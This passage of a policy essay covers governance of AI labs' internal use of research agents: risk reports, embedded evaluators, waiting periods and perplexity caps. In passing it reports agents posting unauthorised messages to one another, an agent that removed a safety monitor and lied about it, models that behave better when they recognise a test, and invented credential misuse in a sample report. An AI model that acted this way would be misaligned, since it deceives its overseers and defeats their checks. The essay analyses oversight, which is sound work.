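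Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He argues that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. A registry would be useful even if he is right, because engineers also learn from records of failure. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is already sufficient to deal with rogue AI. For research agents, that depends on whether the Act covers models that never leave the company, which is unsettled.

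A registry of significant incidents would still miss minor warning signs. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report any concerning behaviour they observe in internal use, even if it did no harm. Under that standard, OpenAI would have reported the notes its agents left for one another in May. But the company that searches hardest would report the most incidents and could look the least safe. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking closely at their own practices. They suggest that outside reviewers keep some findings confidential.

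### Apollo's advance disclosure

In April 2025, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommended that developers write a system card before deploying a highly advanced system internally, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before that deployment. The card would cover the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures.

Apollo also wanted companies to test for scheming before internal use, set rules on who may use a system and for what, and make emergency plans with governments. Two new bodies within the company, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions and enforce the rules. Apollo drew partly on regulations for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, which it found restrict internal access and use as well as sale.

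In the earlier example of a model that starts work on 1 July 2027, the states might hear nothing about its internal use for 13 weeks, whereas the system card Apollo proposes would reach the government before the model started. A few executives would also find it harder to pull far ahead without any official noticing, which was the danger in Apollo's second scenario.

Apollo addressed its recommendations to companies, which can ignore them. It suggests that a government could offer energy or better security in exchange for information. That would give companies a reason to cooperate, but a government helping a laboratory grow may not want to hear that the laboratory should slow down.

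### Regular risk reports

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) set out what a regulator should receive while a developer uses a model internally. Their report centres on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer must consider whether the model or the developer's employees have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

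The developer of an agent that can edit training code could argue that the agent isn't skilled enough to hide sabotage (means), that tests have found no inclination towards it (motive), or that another system would catch a bad edit (opportunity). Delaney and colleagues expect the argument from means to weaken first, as models improve, and motive to matter most in the long run. But motive is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims. The argument from opportunity is strongest when people regularly attack the safeguards to test them.

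A developer would report on any internal model riskier than every model it has released. That includes a more capable model, one with fewer safeguards, or one trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a change seriously undermines the previous safety case, the developer should send the regulator a full update within 14 days. Quarterly reports would cover the combined effect of many small changes. In the 2027 example, the first report would arrive by 15 July, eight weeks before the model's release and 11 weeks before the states' summaries.

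The regulator would see nearly everything, while the public would get a summary with sensitive details removed. Information about how the company vets and watches its staff would go into a confidential annex, because a disloyal employee could use it.

Charnock and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, concentrate on the questions a developer should answer. They sort these into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and want a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If a company can't answer everything, they would put four questions first:

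- What worrying behaviour does it monitor, and how will it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is probably the most useful for research agents because its answer is a number, and a fall in that number would show that people were leaving the process.

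The two proposals differ on how to treat a model that adds no new risk. Delaney and colleagues would accept internal use that isn't meaningfully riskier than publicly available AI. Charnock and colleagues would still want any new use in sensitive work, such as AI research, to be reported, even if the existing safety case covers it. Their stricter rule has an advantage, because a standard based on public models loosens whenever companies release more dangerous ones.

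### A sample report

The following report combines the two proposals for an imagined model called Heron. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry | Proposed by | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to public models | Larger successor to the model on sale, without refusal training | Charnock and colleagues | With access to the model and training records |
| Coding benchmark | 71%, against 58% for the model on sale | Both | The public model's score, yes; Heron's, only with access to it |
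| Work and autonomy | Writes training code, usually for six hours without human direction | Both | With access to logs |
| Human review | Experts read 70% of changes to the training pipeline | Charnock and colleagues | With access to code-review records |
| Tests of motive | Misbehaved in 4 of 500 tests where it seemed unwatched | Delaney and colleagues | By repeating the tests on the model |
| Observed misbehaviour | 23 attempts to use credentials without permission | Both | Only partly, since logs may not reveal every attempt |
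| Monitoring | Caught 46 of 50 bad actions planted by staff | Delaney and colleagues | By planting new ones |
| Prohibited uses | May not put code into live systems alone | Charnock and colleagues | With access to permissions and logs |
| Strongest counterargument | Heron may recognise the tests and behave better in them | Delaney and colleagues | The reasoning, yes; the evidence, only with access |
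| Staff access and vetting | In the confidential annex | Delaney and colleagues | By a regulator that can inspect the records |

A member of the public could check almost nothing here except the score of the model on sale. An inspector with access could check most of it but still couldn't be sure that the list of misbehaviour was complete. The monitor caught 92% of the planted actions, and it caught 23 real attempts. If it caught the same share of real attempts as planted ones, it missed about two. If real attempts were harder to spot and it caught only half, it missed about 23.

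Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify such a report and that a developer could understate its risks. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them if their claims later prove false. That risk should discourage lies about anything likely to come out, but it will do less to keep companies from choosing flattering tests or failing to look for problems.

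### Auditors and the White House accord

An auditor can compare a report with the company's records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit team that reports directly to the board. The auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it, or the way executives make decisions. Such a team might have helped at OpenAI, where senior managers didn't learn how serious its agents' unauthorised messages were.

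For research agents, the systems around the model seem the best place to start auditing. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditing the model itself may not be feasible when a company changes it quickly, and the results soon go out of date. Access controls and logging change more slowly, so an audit of them stays useful for longer. The main drawback is the auditors' lack of independence, because the company employs them or chooses the firm that supplies them. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. This helps somewhat, but the findings still go to the board and not to the public.

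On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. The audits could give outsiders a check on the companies' own accounts more than a year before Illinois requires one. But the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish.

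Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government teams test unreleased versions of their misuse filters. The teams found weaknesses, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. But governments can also prevent such testing. According to CNA, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models until 11 October.

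### Accenture at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators would see more than any of these auditors. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for the work, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead.

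According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to staff. They will also test models and safeguards, and can report incidents. An evaluator with this access at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that noticed it, and could have warned people outside that team.

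Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. An evaluator without an agreed right to publish could know far more than any regulator but be unable to tell the public.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funds should eventually cover the work.

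On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wrote that an AI company shouldn't own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. Direct payment doesn't in itself break these conditions, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to. The two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A harsh report could damage a product that Accenture helps its own clients use.

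Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience with businesses will inform its evaluation, and it plans to bring in other evaluators too. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic expects laboratories to work with several evaluators at once. A second evaluator without commercial ties could expose a lenient report, but only if it examined the same evidence.

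METR is one candidate for outside inspector, and has been discussing a role that it would fund itself. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties are a fair concern in a small field, but a weaker conflict of interest than a large commercial partnership.

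### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the AI research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi finds this plausible, but those commitments were less than Altman had promised.

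Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of those thezvi describes. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't elicit such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use is the most relevant to research agents. For the first stage, though, OpenAI is providing only "selected" models and checkpoints. If OpenAI chooses them, Apollo will find it hard to rule out problems in the rest.

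Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend, but the logs for those days are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can still say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its findings.

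Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who had helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

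OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR the following month. Still, employees who have watched this dispute may be careful about what they tell an evaluator. A written list of what staff may discuss would help, as would a rule against disciplining them for discussing anything on it.

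### Secrecy

All these arrangements let the company keep some findings from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's best evidence. McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is partly justified. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, rivals could copy Anthropic's methods from a detailed description of how it uses its agents, and the risks that worried METR would then spread.

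The argument justifies not publishing a recipe, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone. Anthropic could let a second independent group read the full report and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusions. Delaney and colleagues argue that confidentiality alone shouldn't be a reason to withhold important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it. Each extra reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but adding a few readers is much less dangerous than publishing the report.

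METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat. Someone with only the public version couldn't have discovered this, which shows why it matters that an outside group read both. But METR's own readers are now in a similar position, because they have only the edited version of its report.

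A company can also publish how fast it is progressing without revealing its methods. thezvi reports that OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress. But Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals a big shift of computing power towards internal work, its competitors may feel they have to speed up as well. They propose giving the sensitive figures to regulators or to outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

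Details of safeguards need stronger protection, because someone who knows what a monitor looks for can try to avoid it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving AI system with access to the published report might be the one reading it. Secrets about research methods, however, lose their value as competitors discover the same techniques. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some information about models to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. Anthropic could likewise set a date for publishing each passage cut from METR's report, and withhold it longer only if an outside reviewer agreed that it was still dangerous.

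## Proposals to delay, limit or block internal use

As of late 2026, an inspector who finds something wrong inside a laboratory can report it, but only the company can stop its agents. Several proposals would change that by making a developer wait before using a new model, keep its models below an agreed level of ability, or satisfy an official before training goes ahead. The heads of the laboratories wrote some of the most detailed proposals.

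### From releases to training runs

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, changed his position considerably in six months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for automated research that could make those three risks worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment".

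The June essay covers deployment and release, and doesn't mention a company's own use of a model. Officials might therefore have been unable to block a model that a developer kept for its researchers, even though automated research was one of the four risks. The comparison with aircraft supports a wider rule, since a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly an experimental prototype. Anthropic addressed internal research separately that month. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the company wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

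In his September essay, which led to the embedded evaluators, Amodei also asked democracies and the industry to govern the pace of AI together and to coordinate with China. On 30 November he published a second part with five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026) lists in the newsletter article *AI*. Under two of the principles, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a model or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers would examine models and could block "both releases and internal training". The other three are embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help to improve the next, and capability thresholds that a developer may not cross without matching gains in safety and security.

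The power to block training would reach further into a laboratory than anything in current American law, but it would still depend on officials knowing what was happening inside. When OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June, a regulator with this power could have overruled them only if somebody had told it about the agents' message board. Blocking a training run also doesn't stop agents that run on a finished model. The three state laws define "deploy" to exclude a company's own use, so Congress would have to define the word differently to give officials power over internal use.

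In his comments on the November essay, thezvi supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much effect. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own separate safety policy, so it has shown it will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

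### The waiting period

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work from the first day, and the rule doesn't restrict capability research by older models.

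Amodei proposes that the law set a longer period than Anthropic's own 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his suggestion of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The law would cover any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic may also lengthen its own period over time, according to The Straits Times.

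If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 60 days, each model can spend up to 60 days helping to build its successor. A required 14-day wait before internal use would reduce that to 46 days, a loss of 23%, and a wait of 60 days or more would leave no time at all. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart. If models were finished 30 days apart, the 14-day wait would remove nearly half of the time.

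But researchers can use AI even with the 60-day wait. A model becomes available on day 60, just as its successor finishes training and starts its own wait, so researchers can use the older model to build the one after that, working one generation behind. However far apart the models are, the best one in use is on average older by exactly the length of the wait.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this would slow progress. Let *A*(*t*) be the ability of the newest model at time *t*, and suppose that agents do all the research and that new models arrive continuously. With a waiting period of *W* days, progress depends on the model that finished *W* days earlier:

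d*A*/d*t* = *r* × *A*(*t* − *W*)

If AI ability would double every 120 days without a wait before internal use, a 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to about 129 days, a 60-day wait to 157 and a 90-day wait to 172. On these assumptions, progress would be slower but still exponential. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people and computing power also contribute to progress and the rule doesn't delay them.

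Some critics think the waiting period is much too weak. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that developers are six generations away from a model that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that model by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits, and six generations may be too many. On the same assumptions, the longer legal period would delay the model by 360 to 540 days. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI considers that period insufficient too. As quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says that nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

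The stronger argument for waiting is that it gives people time to study a model before it works on the code that trains the next one. A 14-day wait also looks short for that purpose. A team at OpenAI noticed its agents' message board about 14 days after the first note, and the company connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after 69 days. Those agents were in training or under evaluation, so the waiting period wouldn't have stopped them, but the delays suggest how long a company can take to understand what its models are doing.

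A developer could also weaken the rule by choosing when the waiting period starts. Training produces a series of unfinished versions, one of which may already be a good research agent. If the wait begins only when training ends, the developer could use that version for capability research before then. The developer could also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models and deciding that none of them advanced the frontier. A law would need to cover unfinished versions and compare each new model with the last one that completed the full wait.

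### Safety work as an exemption

The exemption for safety and security makes sense because a rule that kept the best model from finding security issues would leave the laboratory more exposed. According to Parekh, Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues that the company fixed during its pretraining delay.

The same work can make a model both safer and more useful for research. When OpenAI trained its long-horizon model to remember instructions over long sessions, the model became less likely to break rules, but remembering instructions also makes an agent a better researcher. A manager who wanted to use a new model immediately could therefore honestly describe much of this work as safety research, and could dishonestly describe almost any other work the same way.

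An auditor could check the computing records for other work relabelled as safety work. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that in September about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on research and development went to safety work. If that share jumped whenever a new model finished training and fell back two weeks later, the auditor would have reason to read some of the agents' instructions. The jump alone wouldn't prove relabelling, because staff might save their hardest safety problems for the newest model.

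The exemption lets a new model start on safety work the day its training ends, when it is least understood. If the model is misaligned, safety work is a bad place to use it, because an agent that secretly weakens a safety test can affect every later model evaluated with it. Developers could reduce the danger by letting the new model look for faults while an older model or a person makes the changes.

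### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the models themselves. Under his plan, described in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. An agent could remove such monitors. OpenAI said in October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

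To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text it hasn't seen before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity is 0.77, and its perplexity is *e*^0.77, or about 2.15. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

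OpenAI's test uses held-out data from its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once scores fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants a limit because he doubts that alignment and monitoring work will keep pace with pretraining. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit. That limit would have to be above 0.70 to come before the abilities he expects next.

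The plan suits internal deployment because a developer can measure perplexity before anyone uses the model as an agent, and the limit would apply whether or not the company meant to sell the model. The limit would also apply regardless of what caused the progress. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its scores during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. If that is right, keeping new agents out of capability research might slow OpenAI only a little, whereas a limit on perplexity would still stop it at the agreed point. A waiting period should have more effect at Anthropic, where METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

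However, perplexity measures the results of pretraining, while much of what makes a model a capable agent comes from later training. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on OpenAI's graph although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score, would have allowed most of the change from chatbots to research agents. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity, which is presumably why he also wants "other measurements".

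Companies would also need comparable scores, but they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. A rival's model that has never trained on code like OpenAI's could score worse than its general ability would suggest. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would correct for the differences in tokens but not in training data. Microsoft has at least shown that a shared test is possible. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief also endorsed Pachocki's effort.

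Developers normally want their models to score well on the test, but a developer close to the limit would want a bad score and could get it by choosing text its model predicts poorly. An independent party would have to choose the test data, keep them secret and run the test on the real model. The evaluators now entering the laboratories could do this if the companies gave them the newest unfinished versions, but OpenAI's agreement with Apollo doesn't guarantee that access.

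### Safety cases as a condition of use

Some proposals would also require a developer to show that a particular use is safe before it begins. Pachocki wants companies to agree on standards for testing advanced models and for "red-teaming" safety cases (deliberately looking for flaws in the argument) before first use. Amodei's capability thresholds would work similarly, since a developer that reached one couldn't continue without showing enough progress on safety and security.

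Delaney and colleagues propose that a regulator read the safety case while the company is already using the model. If the case were a condition of use, the company could not use the model until the argument was good enough. This would reverse the burden of proof, so staff at OpenAI would have needed a reason to let the June evaluation run.

A safety case covers a stated use, so it can also restrict which tasks an agent is given. A model might have an acceptable safety case for fixing failing tests on an isolated computer but not for spending a hundred hours rewriting its successor's training recipe. A waiting period treats all uses alike, so on day 15 an Anthropic agent may fix a test or start an open-ended attempt to lower a training loss.

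However, it is hard to make the argument strong enough. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and never sees sabotage. The usual statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 30,000 agents that each finish one session a day would still commit 90 acts of sabotage daily. To get the figure below one a day, the developer would need some 90,000 tests without a failure, and even that would be weak evidence if the model behaved better when it recognised a test. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests and current auditing methods to become less effective.

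Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, conclude that approving models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They think the likely result is "safety-washing", in which companies continue as before with official approval. This objection is serious if the judge must reach a verdict on weak evidence and is under pressure to approve. A judge who could refuse until the evidence improved would keep dangerous models out of use, along with some safe ones.

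### Bills in Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Because the bill restricts development, a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model in-house. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared AI development to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake hard instead of easing off. The threshold for the ban is hard to define because models already do better than most people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others, and a court would need to know which tasks count.

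Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it.

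No bill yet contains all of Amodei's principles. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of them but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and limited the government's ability to block dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic did back laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those mainly require disclosure and give nobody the power to block a model. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities and says federal law should mostly leave states free to go further. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and suggests writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes to see whether the company supports it.

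The government might not need Congress to make American companies pace their development. AI Futures claims in a post that the government could already do so "with essentially no further preparation", but one reader replied that no law allows this. The June executive order is voluntary, so it doesn't support the claim.

| Proposal | What it limits | What research agents could still do |
|---|---|---|
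| Anthropic's 14-day trial | The time of use | Safety and security work at once, and everything after two weeks |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | The time of use, and to some extent the pace of the programme | Capability research on older models |
| Power to block training | The pace of the programme, one model at a time | Any work on a model that officials haven't blocked |
| Pachocki's common limits | The pace of the programme | Any task, on models that haven't crossed the limit |
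| Safety case before first use | The time of use and the agent's task | Whatever the accepted case covers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The whole programme | Depends on what counts as advanced development |

### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he summarised the plan as Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, "with a press office". He sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure, and argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but not how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

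This fear has grounds, because the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models. An administration that could also block the company's training runs would have much more leverage over it. In June, Amodei proposed to confine the power to the four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he left the details open. A law could require written reasons, set a deadline for each decision and let the company appeal quickly to a court. These safeguards would matter most when the agency chooses to lengthen the waiting period, because repeated extensions can amount to a ban.

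An administration could also fail to use its power to block models. President Trump criticised Amodei's September proposal within days, and an agency that answered to him might approve every model. A fixed waiting period in the statute has an advantage over a power to block because it applies unless somebody acts to remove it.

Le Pogam also argues that companies with "armies of lawyers" would be able to write the rules aimed at them and shut out later competitors. Amodei's principles would apply only at or near the frontier, which spares small firms the cost but only partly answers this objection. A challenger would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and the leaders would have had years to shape them. On the other hand, the waiting period would burden the leading company most. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a follower can use its new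 model immediately. A limit on perplexity would help followers even more at first, because the leader would have to stop advancing while they caught up, but afterwards nobody could overtake it by training a better model.

### Foreign and domestic rivals

Freedom Bunker's article mocks the idea that China would adopt a speed limit too. Amodei himself says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A fixed limit on ability would use up a six-month lead in about six months if Chinese developers ignored it. A waiting period would use it up more slowly. In the simple model above, a rival six months behind, with no waiting period of its own, would need about two years to catch an American developer that waited 60 days each time. The estimate ignores theft and copying, which could shorten that time considerably.

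Amodei answers that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and related technology. thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. The argument is plausible for a wait of two or three months. It would be harder to make for a limit that lasted until researchers invented a better way to monitor models, since nobody knows how long that would take.

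Domestic competitors are closer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 14-day rule doesn't bind Google. Amodei won't adopt the longer period without assurance that competitors will do the same. Häggström finds this indefensible and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stopped alone, the others would probably reach the same point within months.
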